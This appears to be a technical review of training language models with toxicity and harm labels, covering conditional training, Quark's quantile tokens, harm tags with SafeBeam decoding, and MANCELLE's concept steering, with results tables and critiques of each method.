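With a hard threshold, p(good | x) is 1 or 0 for every sentence x. If 5% of sentences are good, an ideal model given the good token would write each of those sentences 20 times as often as an ordinary model and never write the others. An ideal model trained with the weights would instead learn a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(−s), where s is the toxicity score. This would reduce the frequency of a toxic sentence relative to a clean one by at most a factor of 2.7, so average toxicity could fall from 0.0141 only to about 0.005. Korbak and colleagues found that weighting lowered toxicity only slightly.

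Advantage-weighted regression replaces R with R − V. At each token, a small addition to the language model produces V, an estimate of the reward the whole sentence will get. If the predicted toxicity is 0.30 and the sentence scores 0.05, the weight is exp(0.25), or 1.28. If the prediction is 0.20 and the sentence scores 0.62, the weight is exp(−0.42), or 0.66. Sentences therefore count for more when they are less toxic than predicted. This method performed about as poorly as simple weighting.

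Both regression methods also seemed to damage the model's general abilities, but the weights may not be the main cause. Korbak and colleagues chose the batch size (the number of text blocks the model processes before each update) separately for each method, using 64 for the label tokens and 1,024 for the regression methods. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the released model with labels made 50,354 updates, while a model with the larger batches would make about 3,150.

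In a parallel experiment on keeping personal information out of the output, the two regression methods used batches of 64 and had GLUE scores of 70.1 and 72.7, compared with 72.1 for ordinary training. Their low GLUE scores on the toxicity task, 58.2 and 66.0, are therefore probably due largely to fewer updates.

These experiments don't test a raw score as an input. In both regression methods, the score affects how strongly the model learns from a sentence, but the model learns p(y | x) and never receives the score as an extra signal c, so a user can't ask for a toxicity of 0.02 or 0.6. A fair test would replace the good or bad token before each sentence with that sentence's score and keep everything else the same. NVIDIA's MEDA-R came closer to this because its scores were part of the text.

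Others soon noticed the gap. A commenter on the forum post *[Preprint] Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* suggests extending the method to numerical rewards and warns that this needs care with how the model splits numbers into tokens. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* introduces software that gives GPT-2 and similar models a numerical reward as input. Its developer acknowledges that discrete tokens are easier to use.

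### Adding new tokens to a trained model

A model trained from scratch learns the good and bad tokens along with the rest of its vocabulary. A developer who starts from an existing model has to add the two tokens and give each an embedding. Korbak and colleagues set both embeddings to the average of all existing ones, plus a small amount of random noise.

The average embedding is a cautious starting point for a new token because it hardly changes the model's existing predictions. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them, so a new token with the average embedding gets the average of the other tokens' scores as a candidate for the next word. Since GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, the new token's probability is at most about 1 in 50,000. An arbitrary embedding might give it a high probability in the wrong places.

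But the model then has to learn to expect one of the new tokens before almost every sentence, where it at first assigns them almost no probability. It also has to learn to distinguish the two tokens, because they start with almost identical embeddings. Korbak and colleagues saw a marked drop in performance for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, with more toxic output and a greater distance from GPT-3.

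This matters most when fine-tuning is short. The researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the labels only for the remaining text. At 90%, about 330 million tokens remained, so recovery took up nearly a third of the fine-tuning. Both models ended up more toxic than the one trained with labels from the start. The new tokens can't be the only reason, because the other methods add no tokens and none of them matched that model when used only in fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that it is easier to learn good behaviour from the start than to unlearn bad behaviour later. But the fine-tuned models were also trained on far less labelled text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

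The slow start may help explain Gehman and colleagues' weak result. They also added their tokens to a trained model, but it was trained on only about 150,000 labels per pass through the data. Korbak and colleagues' models needed about 100 million tokens of text to recover, which contain several million labels when there is one before every sentence. A developer with little labelled text may do better with ordinary words, which worked better than special tokens in Tox-BART.

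## Quark: labels that rank a text among others

Korbak and colleagues' threshold of 0.00056 meant almost nothing as a toxicity score, but it picked out a small share of unusually clean sentences. A developer can also choose the share directly. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) sorts a model's texts by toxicity, divides them into equal groups and gives each group its own token. Each token is a quantile label, which shows how a text ranks among other texts, so nobody has to decide what score counts as toxic. With five groups, the method lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 large from 0.520 to 0.035 with little loss of fluency. Training with the labels on GPT-2's own texts lowered it to about 0.18, and repeated rounds of sampling and retraining lowered it further to 0.035.

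### The training cycle

Quark (short for Quantized Reward Konditioning) starts from a model that has finished its ordinary training and repeats five steps:

1. The model continues each of 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. Perspective scores the new continuations, which join all the earlier ones in a pool.
3. A program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into K groups of equal size. Each group has a new vocabulary token, from r₁ for the most toxic group to r_K for the least toxic.
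4. The model trains on texts from every group, with the group's token in front of each prompt.
5. The cycle starts again, now with r_K in front of every prompt in step 1.

Lu and colleagues used K = 5 for toxicity and sampled new texts 16 times over 8,000 training updates. After training, they put r₅ in front of each test prompt.

For a prompt x and a continuation y from group k, training maximises

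log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β · Σₜ KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction with the group's token as extra context. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original GPT-2 (p₀) and the model in training (p_θ) at each step t. This term penalizes the model for diverging from the original, and β, here 0.05, sets the size of the penalty.

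### Cut points that move

Suppose the pool starts with ten continuations, and sampling with r₅ then adds ten more, which score 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.41. With K = 5 and these invented toxicity scores, the groups are:

| Token | First round (10 texts) | Second round (20 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| r₅ (least toxic) | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 |
| r₄ | 0.07, 0.11 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 |
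| r₃ | 0.18, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12 |
| r₂ | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35 |
| r₁ (most toxic) | 0.67, 0.91 | 0.41, 0.48, 0.67, 0.91 |

The text that scored 0.04 has moved from the best group to the second best, and a score of 0.48 now falls in the worst group. The developer chose only K, and the cut points moved because the pool improved. In the next round, r₅ stands for cleaner text than before, so sampling with it should again produce cleaner text.

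Lu and colleagues observed this drift in the real model. At every stage of training, a better token produced less toxic text than a worse one. But text from all five tokens, including r₁, became less toxic as training went on.

The labels depend only on the order of the scores. If Perspective squared every score, so that 0.9 became 0.81 and 0.5 became 0.25, each text would keep its token. *PAVE* (2026), which uses a similar label to train robots, names this as an advantage of ranking. Quark's labels therefore don't depend on whether Perspective's scores are true probabilities, which is disputed, but errors in the order still affect them. A small error in the score can move a text near a cut into another group, though with five groups it's usually a neighbouring one.

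### Results for toxicity

Lu and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the same benchmark and on story prompts from WritingPrompts, a dataset not used in training. They compared it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO also samples and scores texts, but it uses the raw score as a reward and trains the model to increase it. PPO also needs a second network to predict rewards.

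| Model | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, story prompts | Perplexity, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.218 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.196 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

If all continuations are equally likely to be toxic, GPT-2's 0.520 means that about 2.9% of them are, and Quark's 0.035 means about 0.14%, a twentieth as many. The decoding methods GeDi and DExperts lowered the 0.520 less, to 0.217 and 0.128, with perplexities of 60.03 and 32.41.

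Quark's lead over PPO is small on the benchmark's own prompts, and Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs. The lead is clearer on the story prompts and in perplexity. Quark uses labels where PPO keeps the raw score, but this may not explain the lead, because the two methods differ in much else. For example, PPO never gives the model the score as an input.

Perspective supplied both the training signal and the final grades. This is a bigger worry here than in NVIDIA's experiment, because Quark repeatedly rewards the model for whatever Perspective scores as clean, including any insult it misses. That makes the human ratings important. Three raters compared pairs of continuations for 100 prompts from each dataset. On the benchmark prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, with no difference in the rest. Lu and colleagues write that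 raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline, but on these prompts it tied with PPO at 12% each. On the story prompts, raters judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%. They also found Quark more fluent than PPO, by 28% to 18% on the benchmark prompts.

The exact size of the reduction depends on the version of Perspective. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, retested the released Quark model with a later version, and Quark's toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.018. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists plain GPT-2 large at 0.254, less than half the original figure, next to Quark's old 0.035. It also lists GPT-2's perplexity as 25.57 instead of 11.31, so other settings probably changed as well. Quark's advantage is too large to come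 from the change of version, but a ranking of methods whose scores differ by 0.01 could.

### Why the worse groups help

If the aim is clean text, it seems wasteful to train on the toxic groups at all. Lu and colleagues tried leaving them out, along with several other changes, and measured the results on validation prompts:

| Source of new texts | Groups used in training | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
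|---|---|---|---|
| Model with r₅ (standard Quark) | All five | 0.035 | 12.72 |
| Model with r₅ | Best only | 0.014 | 21.92 |
| Original GPT-2 | All five | 0.183 | 12.53 |
| Model without any tokens | Best only | 0.146 | 14.19 |

Training on the best group alone more than halved the toxicity probability, but it made the text less fluent and more repetitive. Perplexity rose by 9 points, and diversity (the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the length of the text) fell from 0.79 to 0.43.

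Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the texts in the best group. With all five groups, it has five times as many texts to learn from, and most of what it can learn from them, such as grammar and staying on topic, has nothing to do with toxicity. The tokens let the model learn this from toxic texts without producing toxic text when given r₅. Leaving out the worse groups also removes the contrast between labels. Because the model generates training data for later rounds, a loss of variety in one round probably carries over into the next.

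The third row shows the effect of the labels without the repeated sampling. Every text in the pool came from the original GPT-2, so the best group never became much cleaner. The labels still lowered the toxicity probability from GPT-2's 0.520 to 0.183, a much larger effect than Gehman and colleagues got from their two tokens. Repeated sampling with r₅ lowered it further, to 0.035. Sampling with a random token instead of r₅ also worked much worse than the standard method.

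The last row is meant to show that the tokens matter, but it's hard to interpret. When a model trains only on the best group, r₅ precedes every text and so carries no information, which means removing it should make little difference. Yet the toxicity probability was 0.146 without the token and 0.014 with it. Lu and colleagues don't explain the gap, which may come from some other difference between the two runs.

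The penalty for drifting from GPT-2 made little difference. Without it, perplexity rose only from 12.72 to 13.29, and toxicity probability was 0.031. However, Abadal Lloret and colleagues found the penalty important in their version of the toxicity experiment, where it helped stop the model from lowering its toxicity by writing gibberish.

### Words in place of new tokens

That version, called ALT, keeps the five equal groups but names them in ordinary words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". Its toxicity probability was 0.004, compared with 0.018 for Quark under the same version of Perspective, and its perplexity was slightly lower. This agrees with Tox-BART, where words did better than special tokens. But ALT was trained with Perspective's scores from 2023, the year of the final test, while Quark was trained with scores from 2022. ALT's training also included a term that encourages varied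 text.

A test on summarising Reddit posts was fairer, because Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained both the word-label and special-token models themselves. GPT-4 chose the word-label model's summaries over PPO's in 50% of cases, and the special-token model's over PPO's in 36%. The two models' scores from the reward model used in training were much closer, at 3.58 and 3.52.

Lu and colleagues point out that when the labels are new tokens, a developer can delete the embeddings of the toxic groups' tokens before releasing a model, so that users can't request toxic text with them. This wouldn't work for a label like "very toxic", because the model needs those words for other purposes. New tokens also extend easily to several scores. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023) gives each score its own set of tokens, so six toxicity attributes with five groups each would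 need 30 tokens.

### How many groups

Lu and colleagues tried values of K, the number of groups, from 2 to 10. More groups gave lower toxicity but slightly worse language. They chose 5 groups for reducing toxicity and 8 for the separate task of reducing repetition.

Changing K changes both the number of labels and the size of the best group. The best label, r_K, covers half the pool when K = 2 and only a tenth when K = 10. Lu and colleagues explain the effect of K by group size, since a smaller best group has a better average score. If that is right, two labels might do as well as ten if the good one covered only the top tenth, which is close to how Korbak and colleagues' labels worked.

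*PAVE* tested the size of the best group separately. It used one positive label for the best-scoring share of a robot's actions within each task, and varied that share:

| Share with the positive label | Score on the LIBERO-Plus robot benchmark |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83.2 |
| 20% | 84.2 |
| 30% | 87.0 |
| 40% | 84.5 |
| 50% | 83.8 |

A small group leaves the robot few actions to imitate, and a large one includes mediocre actions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) similarly shows from theory that a stricter definition of success can increase the improvement up to a point, after which performance may get worse. In Quark, toxicity kept falling as the best group shrank, but the text became less fluent. The best share for a text generator therefore depends on how much fluency a developer will give up, and there is no particular reason to use 30% outside PAVE's robots.

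Recent findings on how many labels to use are mixed. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, used only two tokens, for high and low reward, to train language models to call software tools. They kept failed attempts in the training data so that the model could produce both successful and failed ones. Using the tokens during reinforcement learning as well raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 73.75% to 85.00%, but a Llama model's only from 46.25% to 48.75%. If the test had 80 problems, as the percentages suggest, the gains were nine problems and two. Two labels suited this task because each attempt either succeeded or failed. Finer labels can help when scores have more gradations, as they did when Fan and colleagues put quality scores before web pages.

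*MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of drawing the boundaries between score levels. The researchers trained an image generator on pictures labelled with seven scores, such as beauty and agreement with the caption. The generator scored 57 on GenEval, which tests whether a picture matches its description, both with groups of equal size and with bins of equal width. A version that used 64 equal groups and then subdivided the top ones scored 54, though its pictures were rated slightly more beautiful. Dufour and colleagues prefer equal groups because such groups need no tuning and give every level enough examples. Their results show no clear advantage for equal groups, but the argument for them is stronger for toxicity, where high scores are rare.

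The same work shows a use for intermediate labels, which a model with only a good and a bad label doesn't have. In one version of the model, requesting the highest beauty score gave a GenEval score of 67.7, while requesting a level of 0.625 out of 1 gave 74.9.

Ranking doesn't require groups. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the rank as a reward, so a response that beats 80% of a set of reference responses gets 0.8. *Apertus* (2025) reports that this worked about as well as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, for a language model with 8 billion parameters, and better than DPO for one with 70 billion. As with PPO, the number guides training and is never an input. Nobody seems to have compared putting an exact toxicity rank in front of a text with using Quark's five tokens.

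### What a rank leaves out

A rank doesn't show how toxic a text is. If ten continuations score between 0.55 and 0.95, the best two still get r₅, although both count as toxic at the usual threshold. Sampling with r₅ would then produce more text like those two. Later rounds can improve only if the model sometimes writes something less toxic, which GPT-2 does most of the time.

The worst group can also mislead. If 2.9% of a pool is toxic and the ranking is perfect, the worst fifth contains all the toxic texts, but they make up only about 15% of that group. Quark's first pool was probably more toxic than this, because at least a fifth of its training prompts were themselves toxic. But as the pool improves, r₁ covers more harmless text. This matters little in output control, where the model only has to produce text from the better end. It would be a serious flaw in input labelling, because the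 label on a threatening post would depend on what other people had written.

Quark ranks the continuations of all prompts together, so almost all continuations of a hostile prompt may fall in the worst groups. The model then trains on few examples of r₅ followed by a hostile prompt and a calm continuation. Quark's main test wouldn't reveal this weakness, since it used only non-toxic prompts. In their summarisation experiment, Abadal Lloret and colleagues instead ranked each prompt's 96 outputs separately, which they call "crucial for training".

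Ranking within each prompt guarantees examples of r₅ for hostile prompts, but the least toxic of 96 replies to an insult may still be insulting. A developer could give r₅ only to texts that rank in the top fifth and also score below a fixed toxicity limit. That would keep the most toxic replies out of r₅, but the developer would have to choose a threshold after all.

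## Toxicity and harm tags in larger models, 2023 to 2026

Developers have also built harm labels into newer language models. The results are good, but the labels are usually combined with other safety measures, so their own effect is hard to measure. Nobody ran a fair test of labels against the raw scores behind them.

Google used toxicity labels in PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, also reviews what companies had disclosed about theirs. According to this review, Google identified toxic text with Perspective API and used control tokens to reduce toxicity, but PaLM 2's technical report gives too little detail to reproduce the method. The report doesn't specify the threshold or whether Google scored sentences, passages or whole documents. The threshold can matter because it affected the balance between low toxicity and general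 ability in Korbak and colleagues' models.

### Safety Pretraining: a tag scattered through unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, give far more detail. They trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages, code and mathematics. A language model first scored the web pages for harm on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Score | Typical content |
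|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe |
| 1 | Mild profanity, such as "damn" |
| 2 | Minor personal insults |
| 3 | Stereotypes or prejudice without aggressive intent |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of violence |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats |

This scale measures severity, unlike Perspective's score. A veiled death threat that half of readers miss should still score 5 if the model detects it.

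OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the rest, and each page received the higher of their two scores. This catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text, since one classifier's mistake is enough to flag a page. One small model that Maini and colleagues tried mistakenly gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

They added a special token to the vocabulary that means "potentially unsafe content". According to the method section, every segment identified as unsafe should get this tag, but the score that counts as unsafe is not specified. The threshold would matter, because a tag for scores of 1 and above would cover a page with one "damn", while a tag for 4 and above would cover only clearly harmful text.

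The tag goes at random positions that make up 5% of the segment, so an unsafe passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 50 tags. Safe text never contains one. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, and this turns the yes-or-no label back into something like a raw score. If unsafe text has a 5% chance of a tag at each position and safe text has none, an ideal model gives the tag a probability of

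p(tag | text so far) = 0.05 × p(unsafe | text so far).

A tag probability of 0.01 therefore means a 20% chance that the text is unsafe. Training SafeLM to generate text has, in effect, also trained it to classify harm.

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this probability. Like ordinary beam search, it keeps several partial texts and extends each with likely next tokens. It then checks how probable the tag would be after each extension, discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, and keeps the most probable texts from the other half. Suppose SafeLM is continuing "To get back at a noisy neighbour, you could" and keeps two texts at a time. With invented numbers:

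| Next word | Probability | Tag probability after it | Implied chance of unsafe text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 0.30 | 0.040 | 80% | Discarded |
| report | 0.25 | 0.010 | 20% | Discarded |
| ignore | 0.15 | 0.002 | 4% | Kept |
| talk | 0.10 | 0.001 | 2% | Kept |

SafeBeam discards "report", although it is probably harmless, because the rule always removes half the words. If all four words were dangerous, the rule would still keep two. Like Quark's groups, this cut is relative, so the developer doesn't need to choose a harm threshold for decoding, but the method has no fixed standard of safety.

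### How much the tag adds

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. After ordinary safety training, all their models had rates near zero. The researchers then trained the models further on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to erode safety training, and measured again:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average on standard tests |
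|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Also pages scoring 1 to 3, rewritten with context | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Also refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% | – |
| Also moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| All of these and the tag | About 8% | – |

The rewritten and added text accounts for more than half of the total reduction. The fall from 20% to about 8% is the best estimate of the tag's effect, but it probably includes SafeBeam's effect too, and the reported figures don't separate the two. The comparison of standard tests leaves out the tagged model, so it is also unclear whether the tag reduces general ability.

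Filtering alone made Maini and colleagues' model obey slightly more harmful requests, although it had made NVIDIA's models less toxic. NVIDIA counted toxic continuations instead, and a model trained on few insults will write fewer of them. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text never learns how to respond to it.

They also tried adding the tag only after pretraining, during instruction tuning (when a model learns to follow requests). The attack success rate was then about 30%, nearly four times as high. They conclude that the tag has to be there from the start. But they describe the late-tag model as having had standard pretraining, so it probably lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons too. If so, its 30% is best compared with the 38.8% from unaltered text, and the late tag did help somewhat.

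Among tagging rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, they found 5% best.

### When to introduce the tags

Several of the same researchers returned to the question of timing a year later. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start (0%), after 20% of training, after 60%, or never (100%). Until then, a model trained only on safe text. The best starting point depended on how the model generated text:

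| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Against computer-optimised attack phrases | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on the tag probability, which ordinary sampling doesn't use, so the difference between the columns gives some idea of what the tags do. In three of the four tests, models that used their tags for decoding did best when they were trained with them from the beginning. Sam and colleagues suggest that longer training makes the tag probability more accurate.

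The simpler explanation is the amount of altered text. The model that started at 0% trained on the altered mixture for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for the one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues reply that more altered text didn't consistently make a model safer. That holds for ordinary sampling, where a later start often gave a safer model, but less so for SafeBeam, where the best model was usually the one trained on the most tags. Korbak and colleagues' comparison of early and late labels also didn't separate timing from quantity.

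Besides using tags, SafeBeam also differs from ordinary sampling by searching among ten candidate texts. A comparison with plain beam search would have isolated the effect of discarding texts with high tag probabilities, but Sam and colleagues didn't make one.

They isolated the effect of tags most clearly by training some models with the rewritten text and refusals but no tags. They then tested how well a simple linear classifier could distinguish safe from unsafe pages using only a model's internal activations. An earlier start made the pages slightly easier to distinguish even without tags, but the improvement was larger with them, and the model tagged from the start did best. This suggests that tags change how a model represents harmful text beyond the effect of the other data. It is less clear that they make the model behave more safely, because models with a later start often did better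 under ordinary sampling.

Starting early did not visibly reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% for the earliest start (0%), 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only. More than half of the gap between the 0% and 60% models comes from a single trivia test. The 0% model may have learned facts from the rewritten pages that the others missed. With SafeBeam, however, models with an early start refused slightly more harmless requests.

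### MANCELLE: 844 on-or-off signals

A harm tag can steer a model only towards or away from harm. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, wanted a model that users could steer on almost any subject, not just on a few labels chosen before training. Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has 3 billion parameters and takes its labels from another model's internal activations. This requires turning continuous numbers into discrete signals, as toxicity labelling does, although MANCELLE-3B isn't a toxicity system.

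Their starting point is that an ordinary language model has to guess what kind of text it is writing. Suppose its training text comes only from Wikipedia and Reddit, and let f be the source. The model's prediction for the next token is then a mixture:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

Anyone who writes part of the text can influence p(f | text), the model's guess at f. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue in that style. If f is a separate input, the model doesn't have to guess it from the text, so the text affects the style less.

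*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* shows that a source label can affect toxicity even in models trained without toxicity labels. The researchers compared a model trained with web addresses to an ordinary one, generating 4,096 texts from each with and without Wikipedia's web address in front. The address lowered average toxicity in both models, but more in the one trained with web addresses.

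MANCELLE's signals come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into many features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as mortgages or ecology. Castillo and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features for Gemma 3, a Google model. They converted its numbers into signals as follows:

1. They cut the training documents into segments of 128 tokens and ran each segment through Gemma separately.
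2. For each feature, they took the highest activation anywhere in the segment.
3. They removed features that were too common, too rare or hard to interpret, which left 16,261, and grouped those with similar meanings.
4. They selected the 844 groups, or units, that best covered the corpus. These contain 7,208 features, with a median of five per unit.

A unit counts as active in a segment if any of its features ever exceeds zero. Zero is a natural threshold because a sparse autoencoder sets most features to exactly zero at any given token. The same rule would be useless for a toxicity classifier, which gives even harmless text a small positive score.

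The rule is still lenient. If a feature is active at one token in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance that it is active at least once in 128 tokens is 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or 12%. For a unit with five such features, the chance is 47%. Even after the selection, roughly 100 of the 844 units are active in a typical segment, and a single passing mention can activate a unit.

Castillo and colleagues also use the raw values to choose which active units to show the model. They select those with the strongest activations, between 1 and 48 units and about 12 on average. They rank each activation by its percentile among the same unit's activations elsewhere in the corpus, because units have different scales. The model also receives up to 48 inactive units, marked as absent. It never receives the numbers themselves, but a unit's inclusion among the active units means that its activation was relatively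 strong.

A separate encoder processes this list, and the part of the model that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. By default, the model predicts which units should be active in the next segment and uses that prediction. A user steers the model by replacing some or all of the prediction. For example, when Castillo and colleagues steered MANCELLE towards loans and mortgages and asked it why Kobe beef is so expensive, it compared the beef to a blue-chip stock.

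### When a model has a reason to learn a label

A model can ignore any extra input, and Castillo and colleagues give a formal account of when training discourages it from doing so. Let C be the text so far, Y the next segment and F the signal. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the next segment that remains after reading the text so far, and H(Y | C, F) is what remains if the signal is known too. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

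I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

The average training loss on a segment equals H(Y | C, F) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. The divergence is never negative, so H(Y | C, F) is the lowest possible loss. By the same reasoning, a model that ignores the signal F can't get a loss below H(Y | C). Using the signal can therefore lower the minimum loss by I(Y; F | C), the difference between these two limits. If the text so far already contains all the information the signal carries about what comes next, the difference is zero and learning the signal doesn't lower the minimum loss.

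This gives a simple way to compare the labels in earlier systems. When a label is computed from Y itself, as in conditional training, the gap equals H(F | C), the uncertainty about the label before Y is written. It can be no larger than the label's overall entropy, which depends only on how common each label is:

| Labels | How common they are | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues' toxic and non-toxic tokens | 2.1% toxic, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.15 bits per document |
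| Korbak and colleagues' good and bad tokens | About 5% good | 0.29 bits per sentence |
| Quark's five tokens | 20% each | 2.32 bits per continuation |

Korbak and colleagues' labels also have the advantage of being more numerous. Together, they could give a document of 30 sentences up to 8.6 bits of information, nearly 60 times as much as one of Gehman and colleagues' tokens. This may partly explain why Korbak and colleagues' labels worked so much better. But the number of bits doesn't measure usefulness, because a label that separates two kinds of harmless text adds as much information as one that separates harmless text from threats.

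The argument gives less support to labelling inputs. Tox-BART's classifier computes its six tokens from the post, which BART also receives. F is then a function of C, so I(Y; F | C) is exactly zero and an ideal model would gain nothing from the tokens. A real model still might, because the classifier was trained on nearly two million rated comments that BART was not trained on. But the tokens can only make it easier for BART to use information already in the post, which is consistent with how little their content mattered. Target groups named by human annotators could add information, since annotators may know things that the post doesn't reveal.

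A toxicity label is computed from a raw score, so it can't contain more information than the score, and an ideal model would do at least as well with exact scores as with labels. But in NVIDIA's experiment, the version that used exact scores (MEDA-R) lowered toxicity less than the version that used one fixed number for clean text and another for toxic text. The reason must be how a real model learns from scores or which score the researchers requested.

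Real models also don't always use the information they get. When Fan and colleagues put both a web address and an exact quality score before each page, their model didn't seem to use either one consistently, although the two together contain at least as much information as either alone.

Castillo and colleagues tried to increase the gap directly by replacing the next segment with one from elsewhere in the corpus at 15% of segment boundaries. The earlier text is then little help in predicting what follows, so the model has to rely more on the signals. In a test with a smaller, 400-million-parameter model, this splicing made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting, with no change in fluency. This supports the argument, but the effect is modest and comes from one comparison.

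The signals contain a lot of information about the text to come. An earlier version of MANCELLE scored 92% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when it was given the true signals for the answer it was about to write. The final version, using its own predictions, scored 35%. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is in effect cheating, but it shows that a short list of on-or-off units can reveal an answer. MANCELLE's own predictions are based on the text so far, so they add no information to it. They let a user steer the model but don't make it better at predicting text.

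### Steering strength and fluency

Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts, with ten unrelated instructions for each. A language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 on whether it incorporated the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. For comparison, they also tested Pythia, an ordinary model of similar size that they trained to follow instructions, and Qwen2.5, which has had far more training.

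| Model and steering method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, signals through the encoder | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Pythia, concept named in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, a direction added to its activations | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, prompt, after training on steered replies | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, concept named in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

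MANCELLE steers much more strongly than Pythia does when given a simple prompt, but its text is somewhat less fluent. Its lead over Qwen on the concept score is within the margin of error, and Qwen is far more fluent. The language model's fluency ratings may be too harsh. In a check on 150 replies, people gave full marks to 73 of the 126 that the language model had rated 1.

The fourth row is some evidence against the claim that control has to be built in during pretraining. That version of Pythia learned to follow ordinary words in its prompt by training on the same steered replies as MANCELLE, and it scored higher than MANCELLE on all three measures. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours Pythia because its prompts had the same form in training and testing.

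MANCELLE's clearer advantage is that its steering is harder for a hostile user to undo. When a program searched for instructions to remove the concept, MANCELLE kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 85% for the specially trained Pythia and 26% for Qwen, though Pythia's score after the attack was still higher than MANCELLE's (1.41 to 1.23). In a stronger attack, which adjusted numerical inputs directly instead of writing words, MANCELLE kept 81% and the trained Pythia 33%. An attacker with deeper access to MANCELLE's internal vectors removed most of the steering.

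The concept score also rose very unevenly as steering strength increased. The strength scale runs from 0, where MANCELLE uses only its own predictions, to 6, where the chosen concept determines all the signals. The score was 0.27 at 0 and 0.37 at 3, then rose to 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. One likely reason is that the encoder receives a list of units without their values. An adjustment changes nothing unless it is large enough to move a unit on or off the list, so on-or-off signals may give a user less gradual control than numbers would.

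The extra encoder may also reduce general ability. MANCELLE-3B did slightly worse than Pythia on standard tests, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to training on the same text nearly ten times. Repetition doesn't explain why the smaller MANCELLE scored 0.154 on a combined measure of ability when an ordinary model of almost the same size, which had repeated its training text about as often, scored 0.221. MANCELLE's encoder took up a large share of its parameters, leaving fewer for writing than the ordinary model had.

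### Labels against graded values

Of these studies, the MANCELLE experiments came closest to comparing labels with raw values. They included another version of Pythia, whose prompt listed up to four of MANCELLE's units, each with a level from 0 to 10. This version scored 1.13 for the concept and 1.06 for fluency. MANCELLE scored 1.10 and 0.83 when it chose its units by a similar method, from a one-sentence description of the concept. The graded list did at least as well, but the two models differ in almost everything else. Pythia received its signals in the prompt, learned them only after pretraining, and was never trained with the same units in on-or-off form.

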